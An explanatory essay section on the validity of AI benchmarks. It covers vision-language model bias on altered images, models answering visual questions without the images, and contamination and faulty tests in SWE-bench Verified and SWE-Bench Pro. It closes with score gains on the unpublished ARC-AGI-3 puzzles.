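In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this with pictures of familiar things that differ from the usual version in one detail. They gave animals an extra leg, added a stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and removed a piece from a chessboard. They put neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has, to five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

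All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their average accuracy on the altered pictures was 17.05% overall, 2.50% for five-legged mammals, 1.01% for three-legged birds and 0.44% for car logos.

On average, 75.70% of these models' answers matched the one that would have been right for the ordinary version, such as two legs for a bird. If the two averages cover the same answers, that accounts for about nine in ten of the errors. Counting is hard for these models in general, but random miscounting would have spread the wrong answers over other numbers too.

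When Vo and colleagues blanked out the background, accuracy rose by 21.09 points, so the background had helped to trigger the usual answer. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. On some of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models wrote more reasoning, then fell as they wrote still more.

The models also made this kind of error with patterns they couldn't have learned beforehand. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or lines in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. When they were asked about that cell, the models often gave the number that would have fitted the pattern.

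Nearly every photograph of a bird shows one with two legs, so expecting two legs is usually right, much as grass is a good clue to sheep. We can therefore infer very little from 17% accuracy on altered pictures about how often such a model errs on ordinary ones. The problem matters when someone uses a model to find exceptions, such as a missing part or a counterfeit logo. The study scored only the answers, so we don't know how confident the models were. It tested models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

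### Answering without the picture

A model can also score well on questions about images it never receives. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models asked about a missing image describe one anyway and base their reasoning on the description. It defines a "mirage-score" as the model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. A model that gets 52% without images and 80% with them would have a mirage-score of 0.65. The scores were high on the main benchmarks, and the paper suggests that models can answer most of the visual questions in these benchmarks from the text alone.

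*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, without the images, correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects. Guessing would give about 25% if each question has four options.

Models can answer without the images in at least two ways, by using patterns in the test's wording and answers or by knowing the subject. To tell these apart, the paper trained a language model on the text of part of a test set and checked whether this helped it answer the rest without images. On VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions follow templates, the training raised accuracy by 17.9 and 13.1 points, so the wording and the pattern of answers evidently contained a good deal of information about the correct answers. On MMMU the same training helped very little, so GPT-4o's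 52.3% probably came from knowledge of the subjects.

*KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, describes how models can answer individual questions without using the picture. Sometimes the text already contains nearly everything needed, and the picture only illustrates it. In other cases a model can rule out the wrong options, or reconstruct a standard diagram from the numbers in the question. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) includes a test that removes both the picture and the question, so the model must choose from the answer options alone.

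Models can also answer questions about sound that is missing. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) silenced video clips and asked models about the audio. The models inferred an answer from the picture instead of reporting that there was no sound, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 59.2% of the time.

When a model can answer some of a benchmark's questions without the images, its score overstates how well it uses them. Suppose a model gets 52% of the questions right without the images and 70% with them. Out of every 100 questions, the images helped it with 18 of the 48 it couldn't otherwise answer, or about 38%. Treating the 70% as a measure of visual skill would make the model look nearly twice as good at using images as it is. It can also distort comparisons between models, because one with better general knowledge can outscore one with better vision.

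However, a model that can answer without the picture may still use the picture when it has one. In *EngIntervene* (2026), a benchmark of engineering questions, five models consistently scored higher with the correct images than with none. When given images from other questions instead, they scored 3.7 to 20 points lower than with no images, and they described parts that appeared only in the wrong images. But *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (2025) reports that one small model scored 2.4 points higher on chemistry questions with the image removed. How much a model relies on the picture therefore depends on both the model and the questions.

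### Coding tests with the answers in circulation

Reusing test sets did little to distort the scores of image models, because researchers used the tests only to choose models, not to train them. But a language model's training data may include the test itself, a problem called contamination.

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard measure of programming ability. It has 500 problems, each taken from a real bug report or request in one of 12 public software projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and passes if the change it writes satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024, but in February 2026 it advised developers to stop reporting scores on it (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*).

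One reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the problems over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem in some cases. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had been given the solutions and might have leaked them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

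The other reason was faulty tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests accepted only a function named `get_annotation`, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features that the description left out.

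Contamination raises a score, and tests that reject correct work lower it. About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed. If models could pass these only through contamination, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which was already close to that limit. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled the release notes of a later version of the software, which mentioned a detail that the tests required but the problem did not state.

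Those 31 problems are 6.2% of the benchmark, so familiarity with them could raise a model's score by several points, although a model might also pass some of them by a lucky guess. OpenAI does not estimate the total inflation in scores. Its review covered only problems that o3 tended to fail, so it could not show how often the tests accept wrong solutions. The independent evaluator Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

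OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In eight months, the best models had gone from passing 23.3% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to passing 80.3%. A review by software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. Experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

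Some of these tasks have overly strict tests, as before. Others have tests that check too little and pass incomplete work. The engineers gave this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents gave it for 4.1%. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% corresponds to 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, it passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of those passes may reflect good work on a badly described task, but others probably went to incomplete solutions, so correcting the benchmark could raise or lower the score.

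### Gains on tasks nobody has published

Scores have also risen on tasks that developers can't obtain, which is evidence against contamination explaining most of the recent progress. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and scores models on puzzles it does not publish. People can solve all of them. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.50% at the benchmark's release in March. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

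Memorised answers can't explain a rise of that size on unpublished puzzles. Developers can still train on similar puzzles, so the result is evidence of skill at new tasks of this type, but not necessarily others. The score also depends on the harness, the software that passes the puzzles to the model and carries out its moves. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.
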